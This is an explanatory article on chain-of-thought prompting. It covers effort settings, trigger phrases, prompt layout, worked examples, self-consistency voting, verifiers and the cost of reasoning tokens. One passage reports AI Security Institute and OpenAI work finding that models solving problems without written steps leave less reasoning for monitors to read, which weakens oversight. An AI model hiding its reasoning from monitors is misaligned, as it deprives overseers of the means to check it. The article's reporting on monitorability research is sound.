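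The team ran 18 models at low effort and at the highest effort they tested. The average rise in the strict score varied greatly by question type.

| Kind of question | Rise from low to highest effort (points) |
|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 29.7 |
| Following strict rules about the reply | 28.5 |
| Reordering or editing sequences | 26.0 |
| Basic arithmetic | 19.6 |
| Inferring a pattern from a few examples | 18.3 |
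| Reading text in an image | 5.7 |
| Reading charts | 5.0 |
| Interpreting arrows and pointers | 2.0 |
| Counting objects in an image | 1.9 |

Some of these categories contain only two or three groups of questions, so the order near the top means little. The gap between text and images is much clearer. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and many were near misses, such as a count off by one.

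Results without reasoning tokens differ between models. At its minimal setting, Gemini 3.6 Flash uses no reasoning tokens, and its strict score on vision questions was 14.9%. It scored 30.5% at low effort and 29.2% at high effort, which used three times as much reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon also reported no reasoning tokens at low effort, yet it did as well on vision (66.9%) as it did at high effort (66.7%). Both models could still write steps in the visible reply at these settings, so these are not pure tests of direct answering.

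For questions about images, the choice of model matters far more than the effort level. At the highest effort, strict scores on vision ranged from 4.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Reasoning can also hurt performance when the task is to infer a hidden rule. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built tasks from chess, Texas hold'em, dice games and blackjack, each with its own hidden rules that the model had to infer from a few examples. Reasoning models often did worse than models without reasoning training. Jin and colleagues identify three ways a chain goes wrong: it breaks the problem into the wrong parts, solves a part incorrectly, or summarises its findings incorrectly.

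Written steps don't help if the model splits the problem badly. Suppose a roll of three dice wins whenever it contains a pair. If the model starts by working out which totals win, adding correctly won't help, because the same total can come from rolls with and without a pair. Errors also accumulate. If a chain has five steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the model never corrects itself, the whole chain is right only 59% of the time. A direct guess that is right 65% of the time would do better.

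Jin and colleagues improved accuracy without retraining by adapting the prompts to each kind of failure, so the damage seems to come from organising the steps badly rather than from writing them down. Newer models may organise them better. Kelly and colleagues found that extra effort raised the strict score by 18 points on pattern-inference questions, though that figure comes from four groups of easy questions. Someone using a 2026 model to find rules in data has no good reason to suppress reasoning before testing the model with and without it.

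### Small models that write code

People who run small models on their own machines face a different risk. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) tested code-writing models on 164 short Python problems, with and without a comment telling them to think step by step. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder depended on its size and on whether its developers had also trained it to follow instructions.

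| Parameters | Change without instruction training (points) | Change with instruction training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +13.4 | −15.2 |
| 7 billion | +16.5 | −0.6 |
| 14 billion | +28.7 | +2.4 |

Without instruction training, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) solved 9.8% of the problems directly and 23.2% with the comment. The instruction-trained version started much higher, at 64.6%, and fell to 49.4% with the comment. The changes for the two larger instruction-trained models are small enough to be due to chance.

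Part of the drop came from the experiment's 512-token limit on outputs. The comment made the small instruction-trained model write longer explanations before its code, so the share of outputs that hit the limit rose from 1.2% to 9.1%, and all of those failed. But this accounts for at most 8 of the 15 lost points, and accuracy also fell among the outputs that fit within the limit. DeepSeek-Coder models of about the same size showed no clear effect in either direction.

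This is a narrow result about small models, but it suggests that when accuracy drops after a request for steps, counting the replies that were cut short is an easy check to make before blaming the reasoning.

Some tasks, such as writing a legal opinion, call for written reasoning regardless of its effect on accuracy, because the reasoning is part of the product. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) scored models on how many steps they reproduced from expert analyses of Chinese insider-trading cases. Even the simplest prompt asked for a full chain of reasoning, so the experiment compares ways of asking for reasoning and has no direct-answer baseline. Output consistently improved when the model chose its own sequence of steps, but results were mixed when it followed a sequence set by legal experts.

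### Models that reason without a request

When a model writes steps without being asked, the benefit of asking for them can differ from the benefit of writing them. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt demanded an answer without explanation, one added "Think step by step", and one added no instruction.

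The five models without reasoning training all scored higher on average with the step-by-step prompt than when told to answer directly. The gains ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, a difference that could be due to chance, to 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the three reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3.

Even the larger gains overstate what the phrase adds to an ordinary prompt, because much of the gap came from the comparison prompt, which told the model not to explain itself. With no instruction, many of the models wrote some reasoning anyway, and Meincke and colleagues found that asking for steps then had little effect. The reasoning models could do their built-in reasoning under either prompt, so the small changes in their results show the value of asking for steps on top of it.

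A higher average also came with less consistency in several models. Meincke and colleagues measured the share of questions each model answered correctly in all 25 attempts. With the step-by-step prompt, that share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell for the other three models without reasoning training, by as much as 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also fell by 13.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model.

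The average and the all-25 score can move in opposite directions because written steps may help with hard questions while causing occasional mistakes on easy ones. Suppose a model answering directly always gets five of ten questions right and always gets the other five wrong. Its average and its all-25 score are both 50%. With steps, it gets each of the easy five right 24 times out of 25 and each of the hard five right 10 times out of 25. The average rises to 68%, but the all-25 score falls to zero because the model misses every question at least once.

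A model that errs on 1% of its attempts at a question has only a 78% chance of answering it correctly 25 times in a row. The all-25 score matters most when the same easy request recurs thousands of times and each failure has serious consequences. If a program sends each customer a single answer, the average score is the relevant figure. With self-consistency, the other samples outvote a rare error, so the relevant figure is how many questions the model gets right more than half the time. On that measure, o4-mini gained 5.6 points.

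Later models appear more consistent. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, raising GPT-6.2 Astra from low effort to "xhigh" increased its accuracy on a single attempt only from 94.9% to 97.8%, but its strict score over 16 attempts rose from 74.3% to 92.4%. The two experiments used different questions and varied different things, so they don't contradict each other. They show that single-attempt accuracy can hide most of the effect of reasoning, whether it helps or hurts.

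### How well models now do without steps

The gain from written steps is the score with them minus the score without them, and the score without them has been rising. In 2022, text-davinci-002 solved 10.4% of GSM8K without examples or written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives figures for September 2026 that can be compared with that one. The team told GPT-6 Astra to write its final answer first, set its effort to low and confirmed that it used no reasoning tokens. They ran the earlier model, GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned off.

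| Benchmark, direct answering | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GSM1k, newer problems in the style of GSM8K | 84% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2, puzzles with a hidden rule | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump in mathematics, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as one of several changes that weaken oversight. According to a Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working, while the best earlier model in the tests reached problems of about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the model answers far faster.

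Such figures don't mean that direct answers are dependable at that level. The September team estimated that, without written steps, GPT-6 Astra's success rate falls to 80% on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half, and to 50% on tasks that take probably 15 to 40 minutes. These estimates also depend heavily on an assumption. The model did so well on the existing tests that the team added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Without that assumption, the 50% figure rises to 2.5 hours.

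The baseline will probably keep rising. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found at OpenAI that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design help too. (Less written reasoning also leaves less for a human or automated monitor to read, one of the concerns behind Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.)

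The higher a model scores without written steps, the less the steps can add. On GSM1k, they could add at most 3 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, compared with the 39 points that PaLM gained on GSM8K. A small gain can still remove a large share of the errors. Raising accuracy from 97% to 99%, for example, eliminates two-thirds of the wrong answers.

A small gain from written steps on an old benchmark is weak evidence about their value on harder work. GPT-6 Astra still fails most Sudoku puzzles when it answers at once, so written steps, or a short program that solves the puzzles exactly, could raise its score by up to 69 points. A very large gain on easy questions suggests that the model is old or small, or that the direct prompt used for comparison severely hurt its performance.

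Extra tokens can also improve the baseline, in which the model writes no reasoning. When the September team placed the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 points. Filler can therefore provide some of the apparent benefit of reasoning on such problems, as the dots did for DeepSeek V3. The numbers gave no clear gain on several other benchmarks and lowered performance on one.

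### What a gain is worth

Asking for steps pays when the value of the extra correct answers exceeds the cost of producing them:

gain in accuracy × value of a correct answer > extra tokens × price per token + cost of the delay.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $0.50 and written steps raise accuracy by 3 percentage points. The gain is worth 0.03 × $0.50, or 1.5 cents per question. If the steps take 1,000 extra tokens at $10 per million, they cost 1 cent per question, so accuracy must rise by at least 2 points to break even. If they take 2,000 extra tokens, they cost 2 cents, and a 3-point gain loses money.

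The value in this rule is the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. If a wrong answer also costs $5 to fix, the difference is $5.50, and a gain of only 0.2 percentage points covers the cent. Delay can outweigh both the gain and the cent. Meincke and colleagues found that the step-by-step prompt made reasoning models take 10 to 20 seconds longer. If someone paid $30 an hour waits 15 seconds, the delay costs 12.5 cents, but it costs nothing in an overnight job.

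Averages over mixed questions can mislead here. In Sprague and colleagues' survey, the average gain from written steps was 12.3 points for mathematics and 0.7 for the rest. Suppose those gains apply to 100 questions, 20 of them mathematical, with each correct answer worth 50 cents and the steps costing one cent per question. Asking for steps every time yields about three extra correct answers, worth $1.51, for $1.00 in tokens. Asking only on the mathematical questions yields about two and a half, worth $1.23, for $0.20. The net gain is $0.51 in the first case and $1.03 in the second, because steps on the other 80 questions cost $0.80 and earn $0.28.

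The same calculation works for effort levels. The table below uses the single-attempt accuracy and average reasoning tokens that Kelly and colleagues measured at low effort and at the highest effort they tested. It assumes a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens for every model.

| Model | Extra tokens per question | Gain (points) | Extra cost | Value of a correct answer at which it pays |
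|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 190 | 2.9 | 0.2 cents | $0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6,308 | 12.4 | 6.3 cents | $0.51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2,826 | 2.4 | 2.8 cents | $1.18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6,587 | 4.7 | 6.6 cents | $1.40 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 9,065 | −0.1 | 9.1 cents | never |

The rows show how much the accuracy gained from extra tokens can vary between models on identical questions. Gemini 4 Neon used over 9,000 more tokens per question for no gain in accuracy, while GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 3 points from fewer than 200 more. The rows do not rank the models, because real prices differ and each company counts tokens in its own way. Some of the gains are also uncertain. Fable's 2.4-point gain is about as large as the margin of error on either of its scores.

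A user who wants to apply the rule to their own work needs many test questions. At around 90% accuracy, telling a 3-point gain from chance takes roughly 800 questions for each prompt, or fewer if both prompts are tested on the same questions. With 50 questions, a difference of one or two correct answers is too small to show whether the written steps are worth using.

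## Wording the prompt and testing how much the wording matters

A chain-of-thought prompt contains a question, usually an instruction, and sometimes worked examples. A user can reword any of these without changing the task, and in 2022 and 2023 small rewordings changed accuracy by tens of points. Average scores for more recent models vary much less with wording, and part of the earlier variation came from how researchers scored the answers. But a new prompt's gain of a few points can still be smaller than the difference between two phrasings of the same prompt.

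### Trigger phrases

"Let's think step by step" was the best of 16 phrases that Kojima and colleagues placed at the start of text-davinci-002's answers to MultiArith problems. Nine of the phrases encouraged reasoning, four were misleading and three were irrelevant. These are some of the results:

| Phrase | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | Encouraging | 78.7% |
| First, | Encouraging | 77.3% |
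| Let's think about this logically. | Encouraging | 74.5% |
| Let's think | Encouraging | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | Encouraging | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1% |
| No phrase | | 17.7% |

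Every encouraging phrase scored at least 28 points higher than no phrase, but the best scored 33 points higher than the worst. "First," did almost as well as the best phrase without mentioning thought, probably because text that opens that way tends to continue as a series of steps.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for such phrases. One language model received a list of the 20 best phrases so far, their scores and three sample problems, and proposed eight new phrases that might score higher. A second model tried each new phrase on about 260 GSM8K training problems. The new phrases and their scores were then added to the list, and the cycle repeated.

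The best-known result comes from the phrase "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% on the GSM8K test set, compared with 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no phrase. Yang and colleagues chose which phrases to report by their test scores, which slightly inflates the top score. But the test set has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of a score near 80% is only about one point, and most of the 8-point lead is probably real.

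The meaning of a phrase was a poor guide to its score. With the same model, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" combines that phrase with Kojima and colleagues' best-scoring phrase, yet scored only 49.4%, lower than either phrase alone.

The ranking also changed between models. A longer phrase that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" scored 13 points below "Let's think step by step" on PaLM 2-L but one point above it on text-bison, a related model with instruction training. The best phrase the search found for text-bison beat "Let's think step by step" by only four points. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) cites later work in which the search method's success depended strongly on the model, and smaller models could not easily use the long list of earlier attempts.

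There is little reason to copy the phrase that worked best in 2023 into a prompt for a current model. When Meincke and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on GPQA Diamond, different wordings of the step-by-step instruction made a negligible difference. For the reasoning models, adding the instruction at all had little effect on average scores.

### Layout

Even a prompt's punctuation could affect performance. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of few-shot prompts, including capitalization, spacing, the separator after a label such as "Passage:", and the numbering of options, for example from (A) to [A]. They kept the instruction, the worked examples and their order the same.

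One study tested ten prompt layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more examples and instruction training did not remove the effect. For GPT-3.5, a search over 320 layouts found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so changing the layout could reverse which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different layout. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. A significant result in one layout would probably hold for more questions in that layout, but it might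 not hold in another.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about chains of thought. In most of them, Sclar and colleagues took the model's answer to be the permitted option it gave the highest probability, so the model wrote no reasoning steps.

### Choosing worked examples

The gain from worked examples with reasoning holds up fairly well when their style changes. Wei and colleagues had three people write separate solutions to the same eight examples, and one of them also wrote a terser set. They also tested three sets of eight problems drawn at random from GSM8K's training data, with the solutions supplied there. On LaMDA, the scores varied, but every set beat direct answering by a large margin. The gain also remained when the order or number of examples changed.

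Examples from the wrong type of task hurt performance much more. Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and tested it on mathematics. The tests were AQUA-RAT, which consists of multiple-choice algebra problems, and MultiArith, which requires a number as the answer.

| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
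|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no examples | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| CommonsenseQA examples with steps | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| "Let's think step by step," no examples | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| Examples of the same type of problem with steps | 39.0% | 88.2% |

The mismatched examples lowered the score by 7 points on AQUA-RAT, where the answers had the same multiple-choice format as the examples, and by 61 points on MultiArith, where they did not. On both tests, a user without suitable examples would have scored higher using the phrase with no examples.

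Stronger models seem to need examples less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested recent open-weight models on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer inside a "boxed" command, which marks answers in mathematical typesetting. Widely used scoring programs took the last number in the reply instead of the number in the box, so they marked some correct answers wrong. Worked examples reduced these errors by showing the model a format the program could read. Once the team corrected the scoring, prompts without examples generally did as well as prompts with them, or better.

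The team tried several ways of selecting the examples, and also used solutions written by stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1. These did better than traditional examples but still rarely beat using no examples. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" made little difference in most of the tests, which suggests these models largely ignored the examples' content. Older and very small models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, still gained from examples after the correction.

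Cheng and colleagues tested only mathematics, which developers train models on heavily. An example may still help when a task has an unusual procedure or output format. Sprague and colleagues found one such case in a set of puzzles about assigning people to teams, where written steps helped only when the prompt included examples, which made the last step of the solution clearer.

### Changing the question

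A model that has learned a general method should still solve a word problem when the names and numbers change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on these versions, using chain-of-thought prompting and eight worked examples.

"GSM-Symbolic" also includes a set of math problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

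| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-trained | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that every model did worse on the new versions, but in their results o1-mini improved and GPT-4o barely changed. They suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. Scores varied less when only the names changed than when the numbers changed.

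The evidence that new names and numbers lower scores is weaker than it looks. Averaging over 50 versions makes the new score precise, but the original score comes from one answer to each of 100 questions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov make this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). If each answer is an independent trial, a model that gets 88 out of 100 right has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes Phi-3.5-mini's new score of 82.1%.

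The new problems could also involve harder arithmetic. In one template, the original problem has 62 toys in total, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but one template isn't enough to tell how much of the overall drop comes from arithmetic.

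In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, so any variation when the names change counts against a model. A significance test cannot settle this disagreement about what reasoning requires. A user who wants to know how often a model will be right still needs an estimate that allows for chance.

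Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models with a method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, even before correcting for the number of models tested. The new problems contained larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. For five of the eight, the change was not significant under any of four alternative prompts, so the harm from changing the question depended partly on the instructions and examples around it. With only 100 templates, the study could easily miss a real drop of a few points. All the models had under 30 billion parameters and came from the original 2024 list.

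### Irrelevant details

The drops after adding an irrelevant clause are too large to be chance, but it is hard to decide which answers are mistakes. One problem gives current prices and mentions that they were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices, which is clearly wrong. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. Both o1 models compared the cost of the items left after the donation, and a person might reasonably read the question that way.

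*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On those questions, accuracy fell by at most two points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

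A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had the same small drop as the newer models, so most of the improvement over the original result seems to come from the questions rather than from progress in the models. However, the filter could make the test too easy, because it kept only clauses that one language model classified as irrelevant, and other models may classify the same ones correctly. A second model used as a checker kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, so the line between relevant and irrelevant clauses is uncertain, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero on the clauses it kept.

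A model may use any number in a question, even if it is irrelevant. Removing irrelevant numbers, or stating that they don't affect the answer, takes less work than searching for a better trigger phrase.

### When scoring creates the variation

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. A new prompt may lead a model to write "one half" instead of "0.5", and a script that accepts only "0.5" will record a drop in accuracy. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the variation arises this way. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, then compared conventional scoring with a language model acting as judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.

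On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the figure is probably a slip for 1.7.)

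The conventional method for the multiple-choice sets compared the probabilities a model gave to the options, while the judge read a written reply. Some of the improvement could therefore come from letting the model write its answer. Sclar and colleagues mainly used the same kind of probability scoring, so their spreads may overstate how much layout affects written answers. This concern applies less to Kojima and colleagues' comparison of phrases, because their second prompt asked for a number after every chain of thought.

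Good scoring doesn't require a language model. On MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and they found as little variation with it as with the language-model judge. A judge's verdict may also depend on how its own prompt is worded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. In Hua and colleagues' tests, however, human graders agreed closely with the judge.

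Those human grades also show that wording can still change whether a model answers a particular question correctly, even when its benchmark score hardly changes. The graders marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. GPT-4.1-mini was right under some templates and wrong under others on 32% of the MATH questions. For Gemma 2 on GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%. The averages stayed steady because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

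### Testing two prompts

A fair comparison of two prompts needs to separate the effect of the idea behind each prompt from the effect of its exact wording. The following procedure does this:

1. Write at least five versions of each prompt before looking at any scores. Vary the phrasing and layout in ways an ordinary user might.
2. Run every version on the same questions. If the model samples its answers, collect several answers to each question.
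3. Use a scoring rule that accepts equivalent answers, and read some of the replies it rejects.
4. For each question, subtract the first prompt's share of correct answers from the second's. Then average these differences.
5. Report the mean for each prompt with its lowest and highest scores and the number of versions. The range tends to widen as the number of versions grows.

Suppose prompt A asks a model to solve a problem step by step, and prompt B asks it to list the known quantities first. Each has five versions, and the model answers 200 questions four times with each version. These invented scores are percentages of correct answers:

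| Version | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 84.0 |
| 2 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 78.5 | 86.0 |
| 4 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| 5 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| Mean | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Lowest to highest | 78.5 to 84.5 | 79.5 to 86.0 |
| Standard deviation | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Prompt B leads by 1.5 points on average, but the best and worst versions of each prompt differ by at least 6 points. A tester who wrote only one version of each could have found anything from a 7.5-point gain for prompt B to a 5-point loss. Prompt A would have looked better in 8 of the 25 possible pairings.

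The uncertainty from wording follows from the standard deviations and the number of versions:

standard error = √(2.3²/5 + 2.4²/5) ≈ 1.5 points.

With five versions of each prompt, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either side of the estimate, from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 5. These results don't show that listing the quantities helps.

The choice of questions also adds uncertainty, which can be reduced by testing both prompts on the same questions. Suppose the share of correct answers varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, while the difference between the prompts on a single question has a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the gain would be √(30²/200 + 30²/200) = 3 points with separate sets of 200 questions, but only 12/√200, or about 0.85 points, with the same 200 questions for both prompts.

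Repeated sampling shows how much of the range is due to chance. In this example, the scores from five runs of one version would typically span about 2 points, so most of the 6-point range comes from wording. Testing more questions would not reduce the uncertainty due to wording. Halving the standard error of 1.5 would take about 20 versions of each prompt.

Someone who plans to use one fixed prompt could simply pick the version that scored 86.0. That score probably includes some luck because it is the best of ten, so the version should be compared with the current prompt again on new questions before replacing it.

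## Choosing how long to reason and how many answers to sample

To get a better answer to a single question, a user can use extra test-time compute for a longer chain of thought or for more chains. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) calls the first sequential scaling and the second parallel scaling. In a longer chain, the model can build on earlier steps, check a result or try another approach. Separate chains can't build on one another, but they can run at the same time, and a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the others.

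### Sampling several chains and voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the standard way to combine several chains:

1. Prompt the model for a chain of thought that ends in a fixed form, such as "The answer is 25."
2. Sample several outputs at a temperature above zero, so that the chains differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each output and ignore the reasoning.
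4. Return the most common answer.

One of their questions describes a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM 540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains gave the correct answer, 25. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

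With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The accuracy of the much smaller 20-billion-parameter UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. In most cases, five or ten samples gave most of the gain. Compared with unweighted voting, weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its chain, adjusted for the chain's length, made almost no difference (74.1%), because the adjusted probabilities were all similar. Without the length adjustment, weighting lowered accuracy to 59.9%.

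Voting works only when a program can tell whether two answers match, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than essays. Wang and colleagues found that answers that more samples agreed on were more often right, so a program could send questions with a narrow majority to a person.

For a question with two possible answers, the benefit is easy to calculate. If each of five independent samples is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

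10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The three terms are the probabilities of getting three, four and five correct samples. At *p* = 0.6 they are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right 68% of the time, compared with 32% at *p* = 0.4. With 25 samples, these figures become 85% and 15%, because taking more votes makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right.

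When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 40% of samples are right and the rest are split equally among three wrong answers, a vote over enough samples will nearly always pick the right one.

### When the samples share a mistake

The 68% figure assumes that the model has a 60% chance of being right on every question. When a model averages 60% on a benchmark, its chances usually vary widely between questions. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half of a set of two-way questions and a 30% chance on the other half. A majority vote over five answers raises the first figure to 99% but lowers the second to 16%, so the average falls slightly, from 60% to 58%.

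Errors in this example are correlated across the benchmark. If one sample is wrong, the question is probably hard, and the other samples are probably wrong too. In the extreme case, a model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, so voting changes nothing. If most chains misread a question in the same way, as o1-mini did when it subtracted the small kiwis, more samples only make the wrong answer look more certain.

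Variety among the chains matters as much as their number. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of getting 40 chains from LaMDA for each GSM8K problem. Reordering the worked examples 40 times, using greedy decoding each time, and voting on the answers raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%. Sampling 40 chains from a single prompt and voting raised it to 27.7%.

### Choosing with a verifier

A verifier is a program or a second model that checks each candidate answer, so it can choose a correct answer that only one chain reached. It may run a set of tests on code or substitute a solution back into an equation. If five independent samples are each right 40% of the time, at least one is right 92% of the time. A perfect verifier would therefore choose a correct answer 92% of the time, while a majority vote on a question with two possible answers would be right 32% of the time.

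Few verifiers are perfect. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time, the verifier accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, and the program picks at random among the accepted answers. Accuracy is then 75% with five samples, and more samples cannot raise it above 77%, because 12 of every 52 accepted answers are wrong. This limit depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, so the verifier needs testing on wrong answers as well as right ones.

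The GPT-3 system that held the GSM8K record before PaLM shows how much a learned verifier can add. Wang and colleagues list its accuracy as 35% with extra training alone and 55% when a second model of the same size chose among its solutions. Voting needs no second model and no training data, which was much of its appeal. (Having the same model review its own work is a different method with its own problems.)

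### How accuracy changes with a longer chain

OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1's accuracy rose with the computation it spent while answering. The gains usually shrink as the chain grows. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, set the length of the reasoning on 60 AIME problems. If the model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" so that it continued, and when it reached the limit they ended the reasoning and had it answer. These are the results for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1:

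| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

Going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens added 7.3 points, and going from 8,000 to 12,000 added only 2. On MATH-500, the best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and about 7,500 for the hardest.

The 0.9-point drop at the end of the table is weak evidence that long reasoning does harm, since it is about half of one problem. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues count 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, which would lower accuracy by 92 points with one answer to each of 60 problems.

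*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger fall in accuracy when "Wait" was repeatedly added to the reasoning of three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 82.2% at its usual average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at almost 16,000. The final answers also became more varied as the reasoning grew longer.

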